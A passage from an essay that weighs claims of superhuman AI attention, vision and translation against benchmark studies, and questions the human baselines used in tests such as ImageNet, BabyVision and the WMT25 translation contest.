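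The Chroma researchers also asked models to copy a long run of one repeated word that contained a single different word. This requires no knowledge and almost no reasoning, but the models made mistakes more often as the run got longer. They placed the different word correctly most often when it came near the beginning. The same model can evidently show position effects in one task but not in another.

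Accuracy can drop even when a text is much shorter than the context window. For *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024), Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg wrote true-or-false questions that depended on two pieces of information, then padded them with other text. With 3,000 tokens, far fewer than the models could take in, average accuracy across five models dropped from 92% to 68%. Those models are also old, so the figures can't be used to judge current ones, but the design is useful because it changes the amount of text while keeping the reasoning the same.

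None of these three studies had a human baseline. A person would need several minutes to read the 20 passages in the first study and might well skim the middle. But with unlimited time, the same person could check every passage, and the tenth has no obvious reason to be harder than the first.

### Distraction and conflict

Irrelevant information can also do harm in a very short text. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems that models could already solve. With the basic prompts, no model still solved more than 18% of the problems it had solved before when tested with every type of irrelevant sentence. This is a strict criterion, and accuracy on individual altered problems was much higher. Telling the models that they could ignore irrelevant information also helped, so they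 had some ability to filter it out that they did not use unprompted.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models math problems with distractions that were harder to recognize as irrelevant. In one problem, a man picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Such additions lowered accuracy by between 17.5% and about 65%, depending on the model, with the smallest drop for OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest reasoner tested. Schoolchildren learn that every number in a problem is usually there for a reason, and some would probably subtract the kiwis too. The researchers didn't test people, so their results don't show whether models are more distractible than people.

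The Stroop task is a standard psychological test of how well people ignore a strong distraction. People see colour words in ink of a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. Reading is so automatic that the word interferes with naming the colour. In Stroop's 1935 experiment, people took about 63 seconds to name the colours of 100 plain patches and 110 seconds for 100 conflicting words. The conflict mostly slows people down, and they still get most of the colours right.

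Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) gave the task to AI models in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*. With short lists, the models were more accurate when word and ink matched, a conflict effect comparable to people's. With longer lists, their accuracy on conflicting words fell towards chance, although they could still read the words almost perfectly and did very well when word and ink matched.

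This looks like the opposite of superhuman selective attention, but part of the problem may be visual. When word and ink match, a model can get the colour right by reading the word, so success there doesn't prove it can find the right patch of ink in a crowded picture. Testing models on a long list of coloured patches without words would help show how much of the problem is visual and how much is attention.

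*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) reproduces a classification of how far AI has come in various human abilities. Attention is in the middle tier, "partial progress", and inhibitory control, which the Stroop task measures, is in the lowest, "rarely explored". These tiers are a judgement about the state of research and don't give any model's score.

### Staying on task

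A model can lose track of what it is doing, even though it can't get bored. Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested this in *Vending-Bench*, in which a model runs a vending-machine business over many months of simulated time. It has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee, and each step is easy on its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. However, its worst run ended at $476. Every model had some runs that failed, often after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. These failures weren't clearly related to when the context window filled up, so lack of space doesn't seem to have caused them.

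Mineault and colleagues examine how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. They divide the task length that a model completes 80% of the time by the length it completes half the time. If the risk of a ruinous mistake is the same in every minute, this ratio is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32. The ratio is about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people.

The smaller the ratio, the more slowly success declines. Suppose a system with constant risk, a model and a person all complete 80% of one-hour tasks. By these ratios, the system with constant risk would complete half of three-hour tasks, the model half of five-hour tasks and the person half of 25-hour tasks. The ratio for models has hardly changed since GPT-4, even though, by the paper's figures, the tasks they complete half the time have become 240 times as long.

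Mineault and colleagues think people do better on this measure because they monitor their own work and recover from mistakes. That is plausible, but a group of strong and weak performers can also have a low ratio without anyone recovering from mistakes, because the weak ones fail even short tasks while the strong ones complete long ones. Long tasks also require knowledge and planning, so the ratio is at best indirect evidence about sustained attention.

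Slips on easy questions are closer to what people mean by not paying attention. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which tests for such slips with 136 groups of four closely related questions. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). They averaged 85.6% on the stricter measure, which requires a model to get all four questions in a group right across repeated attempts.

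Much of that drop could come from occasional slips spread over many questions. If each of four answers has an independent 97% chance of being right, all four will be right only 89% of the time. Misperceived images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the exam largely tests vision. Rojas reports no human scores, and people would also make slips if they had to answer 544 easy questions.

### A shortage of tests

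Burnell and colleagues list attention among the areas where existing benchmarks leave large gaps. To help fill them, they announced a contest with five tracks, including one for attention. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data-science competition platform, held the contest in March and April 2026 with $200,000 in prizes.

The best-documented winners of the Google DeepMind and Kaggle competition tested abilities other than attention. Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize in Google DeepMind × Kaggle AGI* (2026) describes one of the four grand-prize entries, which measures whether models decline to answer when they are unsure. zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes an entry that comes closer to testing attention. It won in the track for executive functions, the abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal, and includes simple farming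 games in which the goal changes partway through. Five human testers found at least the battle games, which make up the harder half of the entry, trivial. In the farming games, some models noticed the new goal but still failed to change their strategy. One version of Claude Haiku called its decision to build a farm a critical mistake but kept building, so its failure was one of control rather than attention.

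One entry in the attention track, published on the Kazakh technology platform Astana Hub, tested 16 models on 18 tasks. It used current news stories as distractions so that the models could not have seen the material in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 0.722 out of 1, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.694, which is half a point behind Gemini 2.5 Pro over the 18 tasks.

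The makers interpret the low scores as a near-complete breakdown under distraction. For Claude Opus 4.6, a fault in the scoring or answer format seems at least as likely, because the model scored zero, failing all 54 subtasks, yet Wang and colleagues found it nearly perfect on their memory tests. Scores for the same tasks without the news stories would help settle the matter, but the post on Astana Hub doesn't report any. The post describes the tasks as easy for people but gives no human scores, and it doesn't mention a prize.

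For now, the claim that AI has superhuman attention holds only for watching or searching for something a person has specified in advance. Nobody has shown that models beat people at selective attention more broadly, and the evidence of models failing is mostly too old or too poorly controlled to show that the best current models are worse. A convincing test would give people and models the same material, with and without distractions, let both look back at it, and compare how much accuracy each lost to the distractions. That loss would matter more than which side scored higher without them.

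## Do models see better than people do?

Misperceived images caused most of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, yet image recognition was one of the first everyday abilities at which researchers reported a machine beating a person. The machine did so in 2015 on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that much of computer vision research then relied on.

### The person behind the ImageNet record

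In the ImageNet competition, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, from household objects to about 120 breeds of dog. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs where no guess matched the official label. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, just below the 5.1% that other researchers had measured for a person.

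That person was Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe the test in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015). Karpathy practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more with example pictures of the classes to refer to, and got about 76 (5%) wrong. A second annotator practised on only 100 images and got 12% of 258 wrong. If the second annotator's error rate had been the human benchmark, machines would have beaten it two years earlier.

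The lead over Karpathy was also too small to mean much. The gap was 0.16 percentage points, and the margin of error on his score, which was based on 1,500 images, is about 1.1 points either way. Many of his mistakes had little to do with eyesight. In 28 cases he confused similar classes, such as related breeds of dog, and in 18 he hadn't realized that the right class was on the list. He and his colleagues warned that their result didn't show that machine vision is better than human vision at recognizing objects in general.

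The labels were also incomplete. A photograph of a desk may show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, but its official label names only one of them, even though all three are ImageNet classes. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) used trained people to mark every correct class on 40,000 images, then compared five trained people with a wide range of models. Only the newest models of 2020 were as accurate as the best of the five. On the 590 classes of objects, which exclude animals and plants, people were still about 4 percentage points more accurate than the best model. On newer photographs that other researchers had collected in the same way as ImageNet's, people's lead on objects grew to about 10 points because every model did worse and people did not.

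Tests with better labels and more annotators show that machines matched people about five years later than the famous result suggests, largely because the machines could identify species and breeds.

People also used to be better than models at recognizing distorted pictures. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos et al., 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of unusual images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. The best models, which had trained on hundreds of millions of images or more, beat people on most of the sets. But people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. That is reasonable for comparing a network's single pass through an image with a person's first glance, but it understates what people can recognize when they can keep looking. Models and people also tended to get different pictures wrong,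 so similar scores didn't mean that they recognized things in the same way.

### Faces, places and scans

The case for machines is stronger in some specialized tasks. In 2018, Phillips and colleagues published a comparison of people and software at matching faces. They asked 184 people to rate how likely each of 20 difficult pairs of photographs was to show the same person. The group included 57 forensic examiners, whose job is to compare faces for courts and police, and 13 "super-recognizers", people with an exceptional natural memory for faces. The professionals had three months and could use their usual tools.

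Each score is the chance that a matching pair gets a higher rating than a non-matching pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.68 for students, 0.83 for super-recognizers and 0.93 for forensic examiners. The best of four algorithms scored 0.96, above the median examiner, but twenty pairs are too few to rank it against the best examiners. Combining its ratings with one examiner's worked better than using either alone.

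In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), Towler and colleagues found that forensic examiners, super-recognizers and neural networks were about equally accurate but made different errors. Software is much faster, since it can compare one face with millions of others in the time an examiner takes to open a file.

Locating photographs is a clearer case. *PIGEON: Predicting Image Geolocations* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built to play GeoGuessr, a game in which players see a street scene and guess where in the world it is. In a blind experiment against ordinary opponents, PIGEON ranked in the top 0.01% of players. It then won all six of its matches against Trevor Rainbolt, one of the best-known professionals. More than 40% of its guesses were within 25 kilometres of the right place. PIGEON had trained on street-level imagery like that in the game,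 so it could learn regional quirks of the cameras as well as the landscape, but good players memorize those too. PIGEON may well be superhuman at GeoGuessr, but a holiday snapshot taken indoors would lack most of the clues that both it and human players usually use.

In medicine, the largest trial tested software and doctors working together. Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to this procedure or to one in which software first scored the scan for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, compared with 5.0 in the other group, while radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Gommers and colleagues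 (2026) followed the women for two years and found slightly fewer cancers surfacing between screenings in the AI-supported group, 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76. These data are unusually good because they record what happened to patients. But a radiologist read every scan, so they don't show that the software sees better than a radiologist does.

The PANORAMA study, which Alves, Schuurmans and colleagues published in 2025, made that comparison directly for pancreatic cancer. On CT scans from 391 patients, the software scored 0.92 on the same kind of scale Phillips and colleagues used, and 68 radiologists averaged 0.88. The software therefore did better than the average radiologist under study conditions, which included a far higher share of cancers than radiologists see in ordinary practice.

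All these systems were built for one job, and general vision-language models don't share their skill. *Radiology's Last Exam* (Datta et al., 2025) tested models and doctors on 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. The same group later reported 51% for Gemini 3 Pro, ahead of the trainees. PauseAI's ranking is about general models, and tests that need no expertise are more informative about them.

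### Puzzles for children

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) contains 388 puzzles of the kind found in children's activity books. The tasks include following a tangled line to its end, finding the one tiger that differs from 48 others, matching an object to its shadow, and counting a stack of blocks when some are hidden. Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, completed the whole set and averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, while GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

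The results varied by type of puzzle. People were always right when counting blocks, while no model scored above 20.5%. Gemini scored 83.3% at tracing lines through crossings, but several other models scored zero. Models did comparatively well on patterns with a rule that can be put into words, such as a shape that turns by the same amount each time.

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to 20 children at each of ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. These comparisons are rough because all the children came from a single school population and each puzzle is worth 5 points. The paper also says three-year-olds solve its tasks effortlessly, but The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that they averaged only about 40% in the paper's own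 chart. Twelve-year-olds reached about 88%. The adult comparison is much more reliable, with 16 people and all 388 puzzles.

### Clocks, cars and buses

Most people also learn to read analog clocks as children. The 2026 AI Index reports that the best model scored 50.1% on ClockBench, a set of questions about pictures of analog clocks, while R&D World reports a human score of 90.1%. Stanford HAI contrasts the clock result with Gemini Deep Think's gold-medal score in mathematics to illustrate jaggedness, the unevenness of a model's abilities relative to people's.

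The human baseline is small here too. Alek Safar, who created ClockBench in 2025, tested five people on its first version. The best model then scored 13.3%, and the top score nearly quadrupled within months. When people misread a clock, they were typically off by about three minutes, while the best models were off by about an hour.

A third test, from *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), uses everyday scenes instead of puzzles. It asks about things that a picture or video implies without showing them, such as whether a car can fit between two parked ones or why a man stops running after a bus. The test has 288 questions about images and 234 about videos, and participants answer in their own words, which makes guessing difficult. Twenty people scored 93.1%. GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning set to the maximum, came first among 25 models with 53.6%, and most models scored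 below 40%. Astra did much worse on questions about whether something is within reach or would fit through a space. It scored 22% on these, while Claude Opus 5.5, which was nine points behind overall, scored 59%.

The human score is high partly because of how the questions were selected. Guo and colleagues kept a question only if three reviewers in a row approved both the question and its answer, and 85% of the original 3,466 questions failed. Many of the rejected questions had answers that people could disagree about. The 93.1% therefore measures how well people answer questions that other people find clear, and it would probably be lower on a random selection of everyday judgements. The models answered the same clear questions, so ambiguity doesn't explain their lower scores.

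It is also unclear whether this tests vision or common sense. Guo and colleagues meant to test inference, so they threw out questions that a sharper view of the picture would answer. But when they classified 8,573 wrong answers, they attributed 53% to misperceiving something visible, such as the direction a person was facing, 41% to missing what the scene implied, and only 5% to faulty reasoning about facts the model had got right. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. On questions about what had happened before the picture was taken, Astra's score fell by 14 points when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from "high" to the next level.

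### Expert questions with pictures

On another well-known vision test, MMMU, the best models score almost as well as experts. The test contains 11,500 college-level questions from 30 subjects, with diagrams, charts, medical images and sheet music. According to R&D World's summary of the AI Index, the top models are within 0.4 percentage points of the best human experts. Chen and colleagues cite a higher score, 92.8%, for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 49.7% on the children's puzzles.

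The "experts" were 90 final-year college students, three per subject, who could use their textbooks but not the internet. The best of them averaged 88.6%. A model that matches this is doing very well, but it is being compared with good students rather than with practising doctors or engineers.

MMMU also depends less on vision than it appears to, because many of its questions are multiple-choice and a model with enough knowledge can often rule out the wrong options without looking at the images. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model answered 42.9% of MMMU's questions correctly with the images removed. When Guo and colleagues removed the images and videos from their own test, Astra's score dropped from 53.6% to 6.6%. A near-tie on MMMU is therefore good evidence that a model has broad academic knowledge and can read diagrams adequately, but it provides little evidence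 about whether the model can follow a line.

### Where the image gets lost

Chen and colleagues think that models fail at simple puzzles because they turn what they see into something like a description. The Decoder calls this the "verbalization bottleneck". Words can convey "a red car on a road" but not the exact curve of an edge. In one of their examples, Gemini had to choose the piece that fits a gap in a honeycomb. A person would compare the shapes directly, but Gemini described the options as having a "shoulder" or a narrow "neck", and chose wrongly because such words fit several outlines equally well.

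The "description" the model receives consists of lists of numbers, called visual tokens, not words. But developers often train the networks that produce these tokens to match pictures with their captions. Captions rarely mention the curvature of an edge, so a network can do well in training without preserving it.

If putting shapes into words were the main obstacle, models that answer by drawing should do better. Chen and colleagues tested this with 280 of the puzzles and three image generators, which had to trace the path or circle the difference. The best scored 18.3%, and all three scored zero on mazes. This is some evidence against that explanation, but it isn't decisive, because the generators were different models with different training, and drawing a correct line is a separate skill.

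*ResVision* (2026), a preprint by the AllSpark Team, examines where a model loses visual information. The team followed images through Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, from the first processing of the patches to the finished visual tokens. They measured detail in cycles per token, the number of times a striped pattern repeats within the area one token covers. At the first stage, a simple calculation could recover patterns of more than 16 cycles per token. In the finished tokens, it could recover nothing finer than 0.77. Fine detail therefore entered the network, but most of it was no longer usable by the time the language model received it.

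This explains why enlarging a picture can help even though it adds no information. The detail per token is

ν = pf / s

where p is the width of a token in pixels, f is how many times the pattern repeats per pixel, and s is the enlargement. Suppose a token covers 32 pixels and the stripes repeat every 16 pixels. That is 2 cycles per token, which is too fine. Enlarged four times, the same stripes come to 0.5 cycles per token, which the network can represent. The price is that the picture now takes up 4² = 16 times as many tokens.

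Besides losing detail, the model evidently failed to use information that it had received. The team showed it rows of 6 to 20 objects spread over a width of ten tokens. The language model counted at least 93% of the rows correctly when there were fewer objects than tokens, 27% when there was one object per token, and none when there were more. A simple program that read the finished tokens always recovered the right number. The program had an easier job, because it had practised on similar rows and only had to choose among seven possible counts, but its success shows that the tokens still contained the number.

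The verbalization explanation is partly right, because some information does get lost between the picture and the answer. But some of that loss happens in the visual network, before any reasoning in language starts, and some of the information isn't lost.

Gaps in the training data are a competing explanation, at least for clocks. *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (Fu, González and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models misread clocks because they have seen too few pictures of clocks showing different times. Results from *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), a benchmark of clocks, gauges and other instruments, support this. Many models tend to answer "10:10" whatever the clock shows. Advertisers often photograph clocks at that time because it looks attractive, so it is probably much more common in the training data than any other. On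 other instruments, models favoured round numbers, even when allowed to reason for longer. A bottleneck in the visual network might make a model uncertain about the position of the hands, but it wouldn't by itself produce the same wrong answer repeatedly, which also requires a strong expectation about what the answer will be.

### What tools recover

If models fail because they can't make out details, giving them a way to look more closely should help. Developers now often let a model write code that crops, enlarges or measures an image, and this has greatly improved scores on the children's puzzles. In July 2026, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, published scores for BabyVision with Python, a programming language. ProPakistani reports scores of 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for Kimi K3. An earlier Kimi model, K2.6, had scored 68.5% under the same heading,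 according to Trilogy AI's *Kimi K2.6 Is the Open Model Release OpenClaw Users Were Waiting For*. Claude Fable 5's score is only 3.6 points below the adults'.

Moonshot's comparison with its competitors warrants caution because the company ran it itself and some of its staff had helped create BabyVision. The puzzles have also been public since January, and the same team collected another 1,400 for training, so models may have been trained on similar ones. Tests of one model with and without tools are more informative, because such training should help in both conditions.

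| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, a harder MMMU | Kimi K3 | 81.6% | 83.4% | 1.8 |
| CharXiv, charts from papers | Kimi K3 | 84.8% | 91.3% | 6.5 |
| BabyVision | Kimi K3 | about 55% | about 81% | about 26 |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense, 388 questions | Claude Opus 5 | 30.8% | 51.3% | 20.5 |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense, 388 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.2% | 57.7% | 16.5 |

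The first two rows are Moonshot's figures, the BabyVision row comes from *ResVision*, and the last two are from Guo and colleagues. Tools make a large difference on the questions that test seeing, but barely any on those that test academic knowledge. This fits the evidence of lost detail. It also means that the same kind of model, with a better view of the picture, could have got right much of what the models got wrong in January.

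For BabyVision, the AllSpark Team enlarged each image according to how much fine detail it contained and let the model choose regions to inspect. They used no puzzle-solving code. The model received each enlarged crop with the whole image, because a crop alone made it harder for the model to tell where it was looking. On 50 BabyVision images, the model placed the enlarged detail correctly in the full scene 72% of the time when it had both, and 40% to 58% when it had only the crop.

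With Python, a model can do more than look closely at an image. It can write a program that solves a maze pixel by pixel, then report the result without being able to follow the path itself. A score obtained this way is weaker evidence that the model sees well, and the comparison with the adults is uneven because they had no computer.

Tools don't make models reliable on professional images either. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models code and image tools for 161 questions about scientific images, and counts a question as solved only if the model answers it correctly all three times. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%. Kimi K3.1 Pro answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly at least once, roughly as many as Astra, but only 45% all three times. There is no human score on the same questions, so these results can't show whether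 models are better or worse than scientists.

To answer one question, a model has to read the weight range of a faint protein spot, labelled 22, off a scale at the side of the image. Records of individual attempts show that Astra enlarged the picture once and answered correctly. Grok 4.7 looked at 20 views and drew grids and reference lines, but apparently measured the position of the printed label instead of the spot.

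On everyday scenes, tools reduced some kinds of error but not others. Guo and colleagues compared the failures of four model-and-harness combinations with and without tools. With tools, total failures fell from 944 to 759, mostly because the models missed fewer clues and confused fewer objects and people. But the two Claude models typically took 57 to 72 steps per question when using tools, on questions that people mostly answer without effort. The best combination, Astra with OpenAI's Codex, reached only 59.3%.

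Tools hardly reduced one type of error. Models often treat two things that overlap in a picture as if they were next to each other in space, such as a distant tower standing on a passer-by's head. They made this mistake 102 times without tools and 101 times with them. Guo and colleagues explain that zooming into a flat image can't restore its depth. But people had the same flat images and videos, and got 94.9% of the physical and spatial questions right. They could judge depth from familiar sizes, shadows and which objects block others, and the models had the same clues.

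## Do models handle language better than people do?

PauseAI ranks models above most people at language and says the best ones translate "virtually all languages fluently". This claim confuses how many languages a model can use with how well it uses each one.

Models can handle far more languages than any person. Emil Krebs, a German diplomat who died in 1930, was one of the most accomplished polyglots on record and is credited with a little over 60 languages. The Chinese company Tencent tested general-purpose models on 97 languages for *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on its own translation software, and the best ones averaged more than 90 points out of 100.

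People speak about 7,000 languages, so "virtually all languages" is still an exaggeration. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026), about software for an Amazonian language, cites a specialized translation project that covers 1,600. Many of the remaining languages have little written text for models to learn from.

### The 2018 claim of human parity

Translation is the best test of depth, because researchers have compared machines with professionals for years. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system had reached parity with human translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers rated the translations one sentence at a time.

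In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk repeated the comparison with professional translators as raters. When the raters judged how well single sentences conveyed the meaning, they preferred the machine translation 50% of the time and the human one 41% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When they saw whole articles, they preferred the human translation 52% of the time and the machine's 37%. The raters also found the human translations more fluent, even in single sentences.

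Some translation errors are noticeable only when reading a whole article. The machine translated the name of one phone service in several ways within an article, and each version looked acceptable by itself. Part of Microsoft's test was also too easy, because many of its "Chinese" articles had originally been written in English, and translated text tends to be simpler than text written from scratch. Läubli and colleagues used only articles first written in Chinese.

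When professionals marked every error in a set of translations from 2020, they rated the human translations better than the best machine translations. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) lists their scores on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). From English to German, three human translations scored between 0.75 and 1.41, and the best machine scored 2.02. From Chinese to English, the two human translations scored 3.43 and 3.62, and the best machine scored 5.03.

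### Professionals against machines in 2025

These 2020 translations came from the yearly contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids most of the faults of 2018. The source texts were news, social media posts, speech, fiction and school exercises, all originally in the source language. The organizers deliberately chose difficult documents for three of these kinds of text. Raters saw passages in context, marked each error as minor or major, then scored the passage from 0 to 100. For two language pairs, a formula calculated the score from the type and severity of the errors, so those scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

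Human translations were available for 15 language pairs:

| Language pair | Raters | Human translation | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | Professional translators | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | Professional translators | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | Professional translators or linguists | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Korean | Professional translators | −1.9 | −2.5 |
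| Japanese to Chinese | Professional translators | −3.5 | −4.4 |
| English to Chinese | Professional translators or linguists | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| English to Czech | Linguists, researchers and students | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Czech to German | Linguists, researchers and students | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | Linguists, researchers and students | 90.1 | 92.9 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | Paid online raters | 78.5 | 77.0 |
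| English to Ukrainian | Paid online raters | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English to Russian | Paid online raters | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| English to Serbian | Paid online raters | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| English to Bhojpuri | Paid online raters | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| English to Maasai | Paid online raters | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The human translation came first or tied for first in six language pairs, and at least one system beat it in the other nine. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was usually the best system. Several newer models have since replaced it, so the machine results are probably out of date.

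The human translation ranked first in five of the six language pairs rated by professional translators or linguists, but in only one of the other nine. Similarly, in 2018 expert raters noticed differences that crowd workers had missed. This doesn't prove that the raters' expertise explains the gap, because the pairs also differ in language and in the agency that supplied the human translation. The online raters were also bilingual and had been chosen for good work, and professionals ranked ten systems above the human translation into Chinese.

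Good translations are hard to rate, even for professionals. *Hy-MT3* reports that when Tencent had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations between English and Chinese, their scores for a given translation typically differed from the average by about 16 points. On average, they agreed with an expert verdict on which of two translations was better only 54.7% of the time. A contest averages hundreds of such scores, which removes much of the random variation but not a preference that most raters share.

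The human translations weren't the best that people can produce either. Each came from an agency working to a brief, and Kocmi and colleagues point out that such work gets less thorough editing than a published novel or a sworn legal translation. The Russian one seems to have been poor, since two AI judges also gave it the lowest score of the 13 human translations they checked. A system that beat it did better than one paid translation, which is well short of superhuman ability.

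Counting errors can also favour cautious translations. A researcher with translation experience re-examined 40 Serbian documents and marked passages that departed from the English wording but kept the meaning and sounded completely natural. These made up about 4.2% of the human translation and 3.5% of Gemini's. A mid-ranked system, GemTrans, had the most, at 5.7%, but it also made many grammatical errors. This second analysis, done by only one person, doesn't overturn Gemini's win in Serbian, because Gemini still made fewer errors than the human translator and got a higher overall score.

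Automatic scores are a poor substitute for human raters. Before the human evaluation, the organizers ranked all the systems with software, which put Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT first in every language pair but one. Its developers had trained it using similar scoring software. The software also ranked it first in Egyptian Arabic, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100 there. Many systems had answered in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of Egyptian Arabic.

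The same caution applies to an early result from the 2026 contest. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an AI judge to rank the entries. Machine translations that people had corrected ranked first or second in every language pair that included them, with an average rank of 1.3. Translations that people had written from scratch had an average rank of 13.3. The corrected versions may be more polished, or the judge may favor translations that follow the source closely over the freer ones people write from scratch. The paper concludes that only human ratings can show which explanation is right.

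### Sentences chosen to break translators

Typical texts may be too easy to reveal a difference between a strong model and a skilled translator. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 short texts, recordings and pictures in 109 languages that are hard to translate. One is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The nurses must be men, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the usual Czech word for a nurse, which is feminine.

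For each text, contributors wrote a correct translation and one or more rules that any good translation must follow, such as avoiding the feminine word. They could submit a text only if all but two of up to ten systems broke a rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed all the rules on about 40% of the 911 texts selected for evaluation, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on about a third. Most other models did so on less than 20%.

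The human translations scored almost 100% because the contributors who wrote them also wrote the rules. As a check, the researchers asked 22 other people to rate a sample of 317 examples. Before seeing the rules, these raters gave the human translations 81.4 out of 100 and Gemini's 77.0. After seeing the rules, they gave 90.8 and 68.1. The human translations scored higher both times, but the gap was much smaller before the raters saw the rules. Other speakers evidently considered some of the errors minor or didn't notice them.

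The researchers also showed models the rules before they translated, and the models' average success rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. Some rules practically contained the answer, such as one specifying that "babka" means a pastry. But models that wrote their own rules first reached only 12.9%. The models could usually produce the right translation when given the rules, but they seldom worked out where the difficulty lay.

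### Large and small languages

Models learn from what people have written, and people have written far more in English than in Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers. To measure the effect, OpenAI had professional translators put MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to medicine, into 14 languages. OpenAI's 2024 safety report on its o1 model says it answered 92% of the questions correctly in English but only about 75% in Yoruba. An earlier model, GPT-4, scored 85.5% in English and 62% in Telugu, an Indian language. The Telugu questions were translated by machine, so some of the errors may have been in the questions.

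A bilingual doctor doesn't forget medicine when a patient switches languages, but a model can answer a question correctly in English and get it wrong in Yoruba. The fact is in the model's weights, but the model fails to use it when the question is in Yoruba. Knowledge and reasoning are usually tested in English, so a single score for either overstates how well the model would work for many of the world's people.

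In translation, the gap between larger and less-resourced languages has narrowed. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent reports scores for translation to and from English in 64 less-resourced languages and 33 mostly larger ones. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.8 on the less-resourced languages and 95.2 on the others, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 95 on both. Small models still do much worse on the less-resourced languages. Gemma 4 E2B, which can run on a phone, scored 59.1 on them and 84.9 on the others.

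There are two reasons to doubt these figures. The sentences come from a test that has been public since 2022, so the models may have trained on them. The scoring was also done by two AI judges, one of which, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, took part in the test itself and came first overall. Under a different judge, Claude Opus 5.5 came first. For translation between Mandarin and five other languages of China, including Tibetan and Uyghur, one method gave Claude 90.6 points and the other 70.2. A judge that knows little Tibetan can't assess a Tibetan translation well. Kocmi and colleagues refused to use AI judges for Bhojpuri and Maasai for this reason.

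Human raters gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations a score of 94.9 in Bhojpuri, which tens of millions of people speak in India and Nepal but which has little text online. They gave it only 9.8 in Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, where systems often answered in Swahili, which belongs to a different language family. The professional human translation in Maasai scored slightly lower, at 9.6, but such a low score suggests a problem with the translation or the ratings, and the four raters barely agreed with each other.

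The choice of languages in a test can hide models' failures. A study in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* found that existing multilingual tests tend to overestimate how well models do in low-resource languages. Languages with enough speakers online to produce a test usually have more text to train on.

### A language from one book

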